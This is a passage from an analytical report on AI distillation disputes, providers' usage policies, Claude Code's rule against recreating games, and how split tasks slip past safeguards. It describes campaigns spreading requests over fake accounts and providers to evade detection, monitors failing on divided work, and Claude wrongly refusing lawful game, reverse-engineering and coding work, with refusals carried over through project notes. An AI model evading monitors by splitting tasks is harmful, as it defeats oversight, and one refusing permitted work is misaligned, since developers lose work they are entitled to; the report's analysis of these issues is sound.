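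In a joint advisory on 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but describe it as the core of these companies' strategy. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware of it, though SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they give no direct evidence of this. Some of the detail is also doubtful. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1, but R1 came out in early 2025 and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September.

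China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The ministry said distillation was common practice, including in the United States, and accused Washington of "double standards". Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

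The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published figures can't settle this because they cover how many answers a company collected but not how much its model improved. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that the improvement is hard to measure from outside. The accused companies could measure it by training the same model with and without the collected answers, but they have little reason to publish the result.

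### A complaint based mainly on contract

Distillation is not itself illegal, and the companies object mainly on the basis of their terms of service. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training a competing system without permission. The February campaigns also used fraudulent accounts to break Anthropic's rules about where customers may be located.

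Other laws are harder to apply. A distiller doesn't copy the teacher's code or weights, so the usual software copyright claim is weak. Just Security considers it a novel question whether model outputs collected in bulk can be trade secrets. It thinks charges of unauthorised computer access may be more suitable, because the accounts were fraudulent, but expects any prosecution of people in China to be hard to enforce. Export controls don't cover the practice either. A former US export official says in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that querying a model over the internet "is not exporting the model".

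Compulife is the closest precedent among the earlier cases. The court treated taking enough public insurance quotes as taking the database that contained them. Distillation is less direct, because the distiller collects a model's answers rather than its weights and still has to train a model on them. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether this counts as taking the original model.

The charge of double standards is partly fair, because American developers trained their models on data scraped from the internet, as Just Security acknowledges. But it would not excuse a company that opened accounts under false names and broke the terms it had accepted.

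### What the model and the provider could each know

Claude had no good reason to refuse the data-analysis prompt. The prompt contained no confidential material, many customers want the same kind of help, and Claude could not see the other accounts from that session. If Claude had refused every request for detailed reasoning, it would have failed many students and analysts in order to obstruct a few companies.

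A coding agent that helps build the collection software may see more of the operation. Scripts that save a model's answers and train another model on them are common, and the user may be distilling their own model or an open one. The agent can reasonably ask which model supplies the answers and whether its terms allow this use. If the project folder also contains hundreds of logins under fake names, and the code splits requests among them to hide a banned customer, the agent should decline.

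As the provider, Anthropic could compare accounts, which is impossible from within a single session. It also owned the system that the developers were copying, so it knew that it had not given them permission. A provider cannot tell whether developers have permission when their accounts are rebuilding somebody else's program.

Distillation also leaves a more obvious pattern than most software copying. A student model learns from thousands of similar examples, so the campaigns had to send many similar requests. Someone rebuilding a program needs each function written only once, and the requests for a file reader, a formula engine and a menu look nothing alike. A provider that is good at catching distillation may therefore be poor at spotting a rebuilt program, so monitors should be tested separately for accuracy on divided tasks.

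### Privacy and mistaken bans

A provider can find coordinated accounts only by analysing the traffic of many customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic does this with automatic classifiers and tools that detect links between accounts. In its investigation, it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It shares technical indicators from such cases with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

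Monitoring for rebuilt software would probably be more intrusive. To tell whether separate sessions were recreating a competitor's product, the provider would have to examine what its customers' code does, including code for unreleased products and code that contains trade secrets. The provider could also mistake a legitimate clean room for an attempt at concealment. A company running a clean room has good reason to give its two teams separate accounts and may well pay for both with the same card, so the provider would see linked accounts working on the same program without sharing files.

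A provider could protect most customers' privacy by checking payment and timing data first, and letting staff read conversations only when that data gives strong grounds for suspicion. But this would miss any attempt to copy a model that was small enough to look like ordinary use.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often they ban innocent users for distillation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which covers violations of every kind, reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11 percent of appeals succeeded, but the share of all bans that were mistaken could be much higher or lower, because resellers may replace a banned account instead of appealing and innocent users may give up without appealing.

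Some users say that providers have wrongly accused them of distillation, although nobody has verified their claims. In *Account Deactivated for "Distillation"*, Tommy (2026) told OpenAI's forum that he had used his account only for research, study and everyday work. In *False "Distillation" claim on account with no response*, a business customer described losing access for an application that writes reports from a database. Someone had apparently misused the company's access key about a week earlier, and the customer wondered whether that had caused the ban. If so, the provider may have correctly detected suspicious activity but banned the victim of the misuse.

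*Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist* describes a Google user who suspected that running many sessions at once had looked like automation. Carlini's compiler agents also worked in parallel, so a provider that treated parallel work as suspicious would penalise customers for using its tools as intended. High volume alone should lead at most to a question about the work.

The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. SecureWorld says the changes could include shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or a different style, and that the provider would not tell the account holder. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, but a provider may not recognise them among its other heavy users. Secretly weakened reasoning can be worse for programmers than a wrongful refusal. They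 can appeal a refusal or use another tool, but they may unknowingly rely on a poorer analysis of a bug.

### Work spread over several providers

The agencies say the Chinese developers deliberately distributed their requests among several providers and platforms. Each provider saw only its own share and might have had too little evidence to act. The agencies therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see.

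Some of this sharing already happens. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that by April of that year the three companies were using the forum to detect distillation. SecureWorld therefore goes too far in claiming that rival labs have no established mechanism for sharing, but it rightly notes that the agencies did not specify who would run the wider exchange or what legal protection its members would have.

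The companies cooperate against distillation because it threatens all of their models. They would have less reason to share information about customers' coding projects to protect Adobe's software, and customers would have stronger grounds to object. If the companies did share it, a developer whom one provider wrongly flagged might lose access to the others too.

Even if all providers cooperated fully, they would miss work done with open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own computers. If a user assigns one piece of a project to such a model and another to Claude, Anthropic sees only Claude's piece, and Claude has to judge that piece from the request and the files it receives.

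## What Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules tell a model to do

Developers publish the main public guidance on how a model should respond when it sees only one piece of a project. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one document on how their models should behave and another on what customers may do with them. Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to 12 November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November.

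A customer who lies about owning code breaks the usage policy, but a model that reasonably believed the lie may have behaved as its developer wanted. A model may also fail to follow its developer's rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026) presented tests of how closely models follow the Spec, but these used text conversations and did not yet cover agents.

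### What the documents cover

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the latest Spec, including a new part headed "consider context carefully". The table uses the wording of the intellectual property rule from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version).

| Document | Intellectual property | Users' claims and intentions | Divided tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
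| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Care about "creators' rights" and don't help infringe them | Imagine everyone who might send the message; weigh stated reasons and signs of ill intent | Choose the response that works best across all those senders |
| Anthropic's usage policy, 12 November 2026 | Users may not "infringe, misappropriate, or violate" other people's rights | Silent on how to treat unverified claims | Users may not coordinate "malicious activity across multiple accounts" to avoid detection |
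| Model Spec, 29 October 2026 | In the 2025 version, respect creators and "their intellectual property rights" | Use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want | Take account of an action's foreseeable consequences |
| OpenAI's usage policies, 20 November 2026 | Users may not make "attempts to infringe" other people's rights | Silent on how to treat unverified claims | An explicit rule, but only for training competing models |

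OpenAI's rule on intellectual property dates from the first Model Spec of May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists it as "Respect creators and their rights". The rule's examples were song lyrics and the text of a paywalled article. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* objected that these are very different, because anyone can find most lyrics online in seconds, but not the paywalled article. Next.js's public tests and SQLite's private ones differ in the same way. But neither the lyrics nor the article helps much with a rebuilt program, because copying them reproduces the protected work itself, and rebuilding a program doesn't necessarily do that.

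OpenAI's rule probably changed little in October 2026. The release note reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists changes involving context, memory, oversight and side effects, among others, but doesn't mention intellectual property. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

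Neither usage policy mentions clean rooms or says when someone may reverse engineer ordinary software. Anthropic's bars users from collecting or gaining access to "confidential or proprietary data" without permission, which would cover a competitor's stolen source code. It also bars them from circumventing the "terms of other platforms or services". A literal reading of that rule could stop a European user from studying a program whose licence forbids it, even though EU law makes such a term void. Anthropic probably didn't intend this, since the rule appears in a list of fraudulent and abusive practices.

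OpenAI's clearest rule on divided work protects its own models. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to prepare, grade or select training material for competing models. The ban applies whether they do the work themselves, do it for someone else or have someone else do it, "even if you do not train the resulting model". A contractor who used OpenAI's models only to write the grading rubric would break the rule. OpenAI has no similarly detailed rule for customers who rebuild other companies' software in pieces.

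### One response for everyone who might send the message

When Claude cannot check a user's identity and purpose, Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining "the full range of people plausibly sending a message" in a given context and asking what way of responding would be best overall.

1. Take the message together with its context, including the files, the user's instructions and anything said earlier.
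2. Imagine the different people who might plausibly send that message in that context, and roughly how common each kind is.
3. For each response Claude could give, consider how much it would help the honest senders, how much harm the others could do with it, and how easily they could get the same help elsewhere.
4. Give the response that does best across the whole group, since Claude cannot tell its members apart.

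If Claude could only help or refuse, helping would be better when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, where *p* is the share of senders who would misuse the help, *B* is the benefit to each honest sender and *H* is the extra harm from each misuse. Anthropic gives no formula, and Claude could only guess at these numbers, but the constitution describes both extremes. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine even if most senders intend harm, because they can do little harm or because the benefits are large.

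Suppose a user asks Claude to "make these tests pass", and the folder contains half-finished code and 400 spreadsheet tests with no sign of where they came from. Most people who send this request will be fixing their own program, and some will be doing clean-room work. A few may have taken the tests from a former employer. If these are one in a hundred, refusing is the better policy only if helping each of them does more than 99 times as much harm as helping an honest user does good. Claude's help probably adds little harm, because someone with stolen tests can give the job to another model, so Claude should do the work.

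The second message is "rewrite this file marked confidential so that it looks different". The word "confidential" shows little by itself, since companies put it on ordinary files that their programmers edit every day. Asking for the file to look different is more unusual, because programmers who want better code normally ask for it to be faster or easier to read. The sender might be preparing a public example from their own company's code or testing a plagiarism detector, but other senders will want to hide that they copied a file.

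If the notice names the company whose repository Claude is working in, most people sending the request are probably still honest. A dishonest request is more likely if the notice names a competitor, and a wrong guess could expose that competitor's trade secret. In that case, the best single response is to ask who owns the file and why it needs to look different before rewriting anything. An honest user can answer in a sentence, so asking inconveniences them much less than refusing.

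Anthropic's constitution lets a user's stated purpose change what Claude should do. In its example, Claude should tell a user how to reset the password of an online bank account, but not if the user wants to get into their grandmother's account to steal her money. Similarly, Claude should decline if the user says that the file's owner must not recognise the code. A user's claims can also make Claude more willing to help. Claude may give more detail about drug doses to someone who appears to be a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pretend to be doctors to get such answers. Likewise, Claude can normally accept a user's claim to have the owner's permission, but not if the folder contains a letter from the owner refusing it.

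OpenAI's first Model Spec had a simpler rule, under which the model was to assume that users had the "rights and permissions" to provide the material they supplied, and was not to refuse to transform it. A model following that rule would have rewritten the confidential file without asking. The assumption is right for most files, but makes no sense once the user has said that the owner must not find out. The latest Spec emphasizes context, so a model following it should notice such a remark.

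### Where the exercise fails for divided work

An earlier draft of the constitution, which a user extracted from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, recommended this kind of thinking for users who "split a harmful task into more innocuous-seeming chunks". The approach works well when one piece is dangerous no matter who asks for it. If making a weapon depends on one unusual chemical step, Claude can refuse to help anyone with that step, and the user gains nothing by requesting the other steps in separate sessions.

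A copied program seldom has a piece like that. Thousands of honest programmers need each of its parts, so under the exercise a model should help with every one, even if the program is stolen, as long as the sessions contain no evidence of the theft. Any rule that relies on evidence from one session will miss some copying that is split across several.

Imagining who might send a request works better when the pieces of a split task arrive in one session, because the model has the earlier ones in context. Many people ask for a function that fills in a web form, but far fewer ask just after mentioning that the form's owner has blocked them twice. OpenAI's new guidance on memories and earlier conversations could help GPT connect such facts across sessions, if the memories are available and the model uses them.

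### Instructions that come from another agent

Under the constitution, the sender's role matters more than whether the sender is a person or an AI. An AI agent can be one of Claude's principals, the parties whose instructions Claude is meant to follow. When Claude starts a subagent, Claude acts as that subagent's user or operator (the business that builds a product on Claude). Claude should treat the subagent's output as information to assess, not as an instruction.

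Permissions need more care because they can pass through several agents. If an agent without the authority to approve something relays an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved, and should check consequential approvals against other information it has. Suppose a parent agent tells a subagent, "Legal has cleared the decompiled files." If the subagent can see written permission from the files' owner, it can go ahead. If the files contain a notice that contradicts the claim, it should report the conflict and leave that part of the work until someone resolves it.

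OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and its *Model Release Notes* give the order from September 2025 as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules are OpenAI's own and nobody can override them in a conversation, while guidelines are defaults that instructions at any higher level can change. Tool output, which includes most of what a coding agent reads in files, normally has no authority. But since October 2025 the model has been able to treat relevant tool output, such as a project's notes on how to format code, as having implicit authority when that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

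Text that an agent need not obey can still be evidence. An agent need not obey the sentence "AI agents must stop work immediately" in a file, but it should take into account a licence in the same folder that forbids modified copies, because the licence shows what the user may be allowed to do. An agent that ignored everything in the files for fear of hidden instructions would miss most of the available evidence about where the code came from.

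Anthropic's usage policy requires users to ensure that the agents they build or deploy comply with it, including when those agents act through tools and browsers. A user who lets a parent agent divide up a copied program is therefore as responsible as one who divides it by hand.

### How far a model should investigate

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, but wants many limits on Claude intervening to prevent harms it hasn't been asked to address. Anthropic also wants Claude to "basically rule out" reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now, because it does not think Claude's judgement is good enough. In September 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec, "No other objectives", that prohibits a model from adopting certain goals for itself, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality".

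An agent should therefore not search a user's private folders for evidence of copying or write to a competitor about what it found. It can still decline to rewrite a stolen file, since refusing to take part is different from policing the user. It also should not ignore what it comes across while doing the work, such as a competitor's confidentiality notice in the first file it opens.

Both companies leave wider enforcement to people and separate systems. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use and can warn, limit or suspend a customer. OpenAI also monitors use and lets customers appeal. The constitution tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse, which is a good reason not to refuse over a remote possibility of it. This reason is weaker for rebuilt software than for distillation, because the companies' monitors cannot see what the software's owner has permitted either.

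Anthropic has dealt with a similar problem in computer security by checking some customers in advance through its Cyber Verification Program, where security researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. The usage policy includes no equivalent for companies that hold software licences. Such a program could reduce wrongful refusals, for instance by letting a company register an agreement with the owner of the program it is replacing. But clean-room work doesn't require the owner's permission, so owners rarely give it, and a rule that made models refuse unregistered projects would stop much of that work.

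### General principles and unsettled law

The companies differ most in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Anthropic prefers developing Claude's values and judgement to giving it many strict rules. It sets a few absolute limits, mostly on catastrophic harms such as biological weapons, but none concerns intellectual property. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models follow a chain of command instead of deciding for themselves what would be good for society. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also asks models to use judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

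Critics can fairly object that telling a model not to help infringe copyright is of little use when judges disagree about what infringes. No court has ruled on a rewrite like chardet's, and the two Compulife trials ended in opposite results. A model applying such law may refuse lawful work or help with unlawful work, and it may reach different conclusions about the same facts in different sessions. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the new Spec, that many of its added examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several reasons support the same answer, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

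Fixed rules would make a model's answers more consistent, but many of those answers would be wrong. A ban on editing files marked confidential would stop programmers from using a coding agent on their employers' code. A ban on decompilation would block work that European law protects, and a ban on imitating named products would have blocked vinext. Anthropic says in its constitution that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate but cannot anticipate every situation. In October 2026, it nevertheless added to Claude Code's instructions a narrow rule against recreating existing games.

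An agent can often act sensibly without resolving the legal question, which weakens the objection. Whether a folder came from a former employer, for example, is a question of fact, and the user usually knows the answer. If the facts are clear and only the law is uncertain, as with a rewrite of public code, the agent can describe the risk and let the user decide, since the user may have to defend the decision in court.

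Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the company covers API customers (those who use its models through their own software) against claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights. This protection does not apply if the customer "knew or should have known" of the infringement, so a customer who ignores an agent's written warning about a stolen file could find it harder to claim.

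Mowshowitz's criticism also suggests that both companies could improve their rules by publishing worked examples in which one fact changes the answer. For instance, a pair of examples could show the same request to rewrite a file, first with the user's own company in the copyright notice and then with a competitor's. A model would learn more from such a pair than from another general instruction to respect intellectual property, and users could see in advance which facts they need to provide.

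## Claude Code's rule against recreating existing games

Anthropic's constitution leaves most questions about copying to Claude's judgement. In October 2026, the company tried a specific instruction for video games, adding two sentences to the text that Claude Code gives the model. Developers soon complained that Claude was refusing lawful work, and Anthropic revised the rule within a week of its discovery.

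### How the rule appeared and changed

Claude Opus 5.5 had made games much easier to build. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) describes making four games in a few weeks without looking at the code, and says he enjoyed playing them.

On 30 October a YouTuber called Chasm published the new rule on X. In the post, quoted in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026), Chasm wrote that Anthropic's servers began sending the text around 27 October and that users had no setting to turn it off. Under the rule's first sentence, Claude should go ahead with original games, new games in an existing genre, and games that use the user's own designs and artwork. The second sentence tells Claude not to recreate "a specific existing game", whatever new name the user gives it and even if the user describes it as original.

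Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the change the same day in a post reprinted in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026). He wrote that the two sentences applied to Claude Code on Opus 5.5 and that "using Claude to infringe IP is against our usage policy". He asked users to contact him if Claude refused to work on something that was theirs. *Anthropic may be cracking down on use of Claude* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that a spokesperson referred the trade publication Game Developer to this post when it asked about the rule. Claude Code's changelog did not mention the rule.

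Anthropic had already faced criticism that year for a hidden safeguard that made Claude less effective at some AI development work. It apologised in June, and Willison (2026) welcomed its decision to make the safeguard visible. The game rule was less deceptive because Claude refused openly, but until Chasm published the rule's text, developers could not easily tell what they needed to explain.

The only revision reported so far came on 5 November. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reports that Claude now offers to build an original game in the same genre when asked for a copy. Osmani acknowledged that Claude had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built". This change helps someone who wanted that kind of game, but not a developer who has permission to recreate a particular one.

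### What the wording covers

The rule covers only games. Neither of its sentences would have stopped ArtCraft from using the same model to imitate Photoshop a few weeks earlier. There is some legal reason to treat games differently, because much of a game consists of artwork, music, characters and story, which copyright protects more strongly than functions. In Tetris Holding v. Xio (2012), a developer had written its own code for a falling-block game and argued that it had copied only the rules. A federal court in New Jersey agreed that nobody can own the rules, but found that the developer had copied the look of the pieces and the board. A faithful copy of a game is therefore more likely to infringe than a faithful copy of a spreadsheet program.

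It is still hard to distinguish a genre from a specific game. Irvin, Taub and Choi (2023), in *AI Generated Video Games Are Coming*, ask when a new AI-made game in the same genre would violate the original owner's rights, and consider copyright law uncertain on several such issues. Takahashi gives the example of a "match-3 game like Candy Crush". A user who asks for this names a specific game but may want only the genre, in which players line up three matching pieces. Claude could build such a game with new artwork and levels. If the user then asked for Candy Crush's own levels in the same order, they would clearly be asking for a recreation.

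The instruction to disregard a new name is sensible, because a user can rename a project in seconds. If the design notes describe every character and level of a rival's demo, calling the result original should not change Claude's answer. However, the rule doesn't specify which claims should change the answer. It doesn't cover permission or the source of the artwork or code, though files extracted from someone else's game would be better evidence of copying than the game's name.

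Osmani's explanation was narrower than the rule. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to steer Claude away from "someone else's specific game", but the text Claude received doesn't include the words "someone else's". A studio that wants to rebuild its own old game depends on Claude giving more weight to the first sentence, which allows the user's own designs, than to the second. Adding "someone else's" and "without permission" to the second would have removed much of the conflict between the two sentences.

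| Project | The rule as written | Osmani's explanation | What matters most for copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| New game in a familiar genre | Allows it | Allows it | Whether it copies another game's particular artwork or design |
| Studio rebuilding its own old game | One sentence allows it, the other forbids it | Allows it | The studio's ownership |
| Digital version of a board game for its rights holder | Forbids it | Unclear, since the game is someone else's but the work is authorised | The rights holder's permission |
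| Renamed copy of a rival's demo | Forbids it | Forbids it | How much protected material it copies |
| One jumping function for that copy | Allows it, unless the session reveals the game | Allows it, unless the session reveals the game | Whether the function copies existing code |

The last row is the weak point for split tasks. Claude can apply the rule only when it recognises the game, so someone who gives each session an unnamed piece may never receive a refusal. A licensed developer who writes the game's title in the project notes is more likely to get one. Even when Claude recognises the game, it may not refuse, because the rule is guidance for the model and does not guarantee a refusal (Kicevski, 2026, *Anthropic Adds a Claude Code Rule Against Recreating Existing Games*).

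### The Conflict Simulations complaint

The owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients, complained about the rule on 30 October in issue 106167 on Claude Code's public GitHub tracker. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that a "blanket category rule" cannot distinguish piracy from "commissioned professional work for a game's owner".

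The developer later added an update, which gives an unexpected order of events.

1. Around 27 October, Anthropic's servers reportedly began sending the rule.
2. Claude continued to work on the wargames.
3. The developer asked Claude to check whether the rule affected the projects.
4. Claude began refusing the work and cited an instruction against reproducing games.
5. The developer opened new sessions on the same code, and Claude refused there too.

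If this account is right, the rule did not stop the work until the developer drew attention to it. Claude may have been handling one function or screen at a time, with no reason to consider whether the finished program matched an existing game. The developer's question made it compare the whole project with the rule. Claude was right to answer honestly, but the result gives developers a reason not to ask. Anthropic may instead have changed something on its servers during those days, or Claude may have applied the rule inconsistently from the start. One developer's account isn't enough to show which explanation is correct.

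It is also unclear whether the refusal was wrong. Constantin writes that the clients "own the games", which could mean that they hold the rights or that they own boxed copies. Anyone may use a game's rules of play, but only the rights holder can authorise a developer to reproduce its map, artwork or rulebook in a digital version. One commenter on GitHub similarly argued that unless the work was for the rights holders, it was no different from any other reverse-engineered port.

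Claude could have asked who held the rights and which material the developer planned to copy. But according to the developer, Anthropic's support bot said the policy covered every customer without exception. The developer then filed an appeal, and support later passed both tickets to staff.

### How a refusal may pass to the next session

Another commenter suggested that the refusal was now carrying over through the project's memory or Git history, and the developer said they would try to clear it. This could happen because new sessions receive both. After the developer's question, Claude might have saved a note such as "This project recreates existing games and is not allowed." The next session could treat that note as fact, with no record of what the client had agreed to.

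But the new sessions also received the rule, so they could have reached the same conclusion without any note. The developer could test this by copying the project into a new folder without its notes or history, then giving a fresh session an ordinary task that Claude had completed before the refusals began. If Claude did the task there but still refused it in the original folder, the notes or history would probably be the cause. Restoring them one at a time would show which. Each test would need several runs, because a model does not always give the same answer.

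Earlier complaints make both explanations more plausible. AI Productivity describes a report that the word "OpenClaw" in a project's commit messages, the short descriptions saved with each change, altered Claude Code's behaviour. The cause was unclear, so this is weak evidence that version history can trigger a restriction. The bug report *Regression* shows how an agent can interpret an added instruction too broadly. Each time Anthropic's managed agents read a file, they received a reminder to check for malware. They confirmed the code was harmless, but took the reminder to mean they could not write any code, and stopped. The customer had to pay for each of these sessions.

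Claude should pass some warnings between sessions, such as the discovery that a folder contains a competitor's stolen files. But a note that gives only a verdict can spread a mistake to every later session, so Claude should record the evidence, for instance "The user says the client holds the rights to this wargame. The folder contains no contract." If the user later adds the contract, Claude can reconsider in a new session.

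If Claude finds a refusal recorded in notes from an earlier session, it should treat the refusal as a report to check, as Anthropic wants it to do with a relayed approval. Such notes do little to prevent deliberate copying, because users can delete them. They are more likely to affect honest users who don't know the notes exist.

### Other blocks reported at the same time

Some users complained that Opus 5.5 was also blocking harmless reverse engineering, including work with the REA tool. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* suggested on 31 October that the game rule might be the cause. Two days later, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* included direct reports of these blocks, but Osmani explained only the game restriction. The rule does not mention reverse engineering, and it should not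 affect someone who is studying a printer driver.

Constantin describes separate cases in which Claude Code's cyber safeguards flagged a developer's anti-cheat code and a security review of another developer's own game. Anti-cheat software often inspects other programs running on a player's computer, as malware may, so a security filter could flag it even without a rule about games. The cyber safeguards also came before the rule against recreating games. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic had acknowledged that new cyber protections might flag legitimate defensive work. Constantin notes Tom's Hardware's view that the timing of the two kinds of restriction may be a coincidence.

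Some news coverage treated all of these blocks as one policy. Leong describes the new restrictions as covering reverse engineering, and Parreno's headline mentions decompilation. A developer who believes this coverage could spend hours explaining who owns a game when a security filter caused the refusal. Claude Code could prevent this confusion by naming the rule or safeguard behind each refusal.

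### Clones and studios' fears

Anthropic had good reason to worry about copied games. *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games* (Bhutia, 2026) describes ArkWeb, a fan project that let players swing as Spider-Man through the Gotham City of a Batman game from a different publisher. Other projects made World of Warcraft and Grand Theft Auto: Vice City playable in a web browser. GamesRadar+'s *Amid Steam's battle with AI clones, Claude stops users from "recreating" games* mentions a PC version of Bloodborne whose credits showed that Claude had helped with almost every part.

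Small studios faced a more immediate threat. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, runs Next Fest, an event where developers publish free demos. Kicevski reports that the latest one had twice as many demos as the one before, mostly because of AI-assisted games. Some studios cancelled public demos for fear that people would reverse-engineer them into copies. According to Tom's Hardware, extortionists also threatened to turn developers' demos into complete games and release them before the originals.

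Copyright law offers these developers limited help. A clone can take an original's customers in its first weeks on sale, and a small studio may not be able to afford a lawsuit. An agent that refuses to build the clone can prevent harm that a court could only compensate much later.

Game stores can also act, and they have better evidence than an agent. A reviewer can compare a finished game with the original and hear from the original's owner, even if the developer built it over fifty sessions or with several models. Tom Giardino of Valve, which runs Steam, told developers that the company did not want to decide which tools they could use, and he offered no specific remedy for cloning. But Roblox, a platform where users publish their own games, banned AI-made ports of Halo and Left 4 Dead, Parreno writes.

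### Lawful and preservation work

Studios often hire contractors to move their games to new devices, which is lawful work that necessarily recreates an existing game. Anthropic had promoted a similar project at its 2026 developer conference, where a session explained how one person used Claude to revive an online role-playing game from 1999 (Anthropic, 2026). Claude explored the original, built its own tools and moved the game to modern technology. Whether such a project is lawful depends on who holds the rights, but the second sentence of the rule would forbid it either way.

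Researchers recreate games too. In March 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published a review of a text-based version of the card game Slay the Spire (METR, 2026). An existing game is useful for such tests because reviewers can check the copy against the original. The reviewer found, for example, that the copy's shop sold six cards instead of seven and that some enemies split at the wrong time. Claude Code's rule makes no exception for these tests, even if nobody plans to publish the game.

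The argument from preservation is less straightforward. Bhutia cites an estimate that about 87 percent of pre-2010 games are "critically endangered". Hobbyists keep some old games playable by decompiling and rebuilding them for newer machines. Willison describes a project to decompile Snowboard Kids 2, a Nintendo 64 game, by writing code that compiles to the same bytes as the original. The developer had matched 20 percent of the code in early September 2025 and 25 percent by 17 November. Claude Code and a newer model helped raise the figure to 45 percent by 2 December.

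That project may preserve a game that would otherwise disappear, but this doesn't make it lawful. Code written to match the original's bytes is much closer to a copy than a clean-room program is, and copyright usually lasts long after a game goes off sale. An agent can still help without copying the code, for example by documenting how the game behaves or writing tools to catalogue its files. Before helping to reconstruct the code, it should ask whether the user has the owner's permission or another legal basis.

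### A way to verify professionals

The owner of Conflict Simulations asked Anthropic to aim the rule at actual copyright infringement and to let professionals verify themselves. Security researchers could already apply for verification, though PiunikaWeb found it unclear how long approval took. Game developers could contact support or Osmani, but one employee can correct only individual mistakes, not review every commissioned game.

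Verification would be fairly easy for many games because their developers control a public page for them. Anthropic could ask a studio to prove that it controls a game by placing a code on the game's Steam page. The studio could then confirm which contractors work for it. The approval should name the game, since otherwise a contractor with permission to adapt one wargame could use it to copy others. It should also apply to the whole project, so that new sessions and subagents receive it without the user explaining everything again.

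Anthropic should not require Claude to verify permission for every recreation. Some people need no permission, such as a programmer who writes a new engine for an old game without copying its code or artwork. Others have only an informal agreement with a small studio. Claude can normally accept their explanation. Verification is most useful when the files contradict what the user said, such as by containing another studio's copyright notices.

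### Moving to open-weight models

Refusals may also send copiers to models that Anthropic does not control. PiunikaWeb reports a similar argument about computer security from Tim Becker, who said that serious attackers host their own models, so Anthropic's blocks mostly affect defenders. Game copiers can do the same, because Anthropic can't add its rule to an open-weight model on someone else's computer. They may not need the newest model either. In August, before Opus 5.5 came out, Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) described playable demos gamers had built with language models, many of them resembling popular shooters such as Call of Duty.

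Some copiers may not bother to switch models, because the clone could be worse or take longer to make. Willison found Opus 5.5 much better than earlier models at 3D modelling, music and game design. Even a short delay could help a studio that is about to release the original. But copying a finished game requires less design skill than inventing one, so a copier loses less by switching than an original developer would. Some users might also be able to switch to another Anthropic model or product, because the rule Osmani described applies to one model in one product.

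Honest developers can also switch AI services, so a wrongful refusal harms them less. But switching takes time, and a client's contract may restrict which services can receive unreleased code. Anthropic could measure part of this harm by reviewing a sample of refusals for mistakes and checking how many of the wrongly refused users stopped using Claude Code.

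## Benchmarks that test agents and monitors on divided tasks

Claude can apply Anthropic's rule about games only if it recognises the game, which is hard from one small piece. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reported that criminals split risky work across sessions and files to get past models' safeguards.

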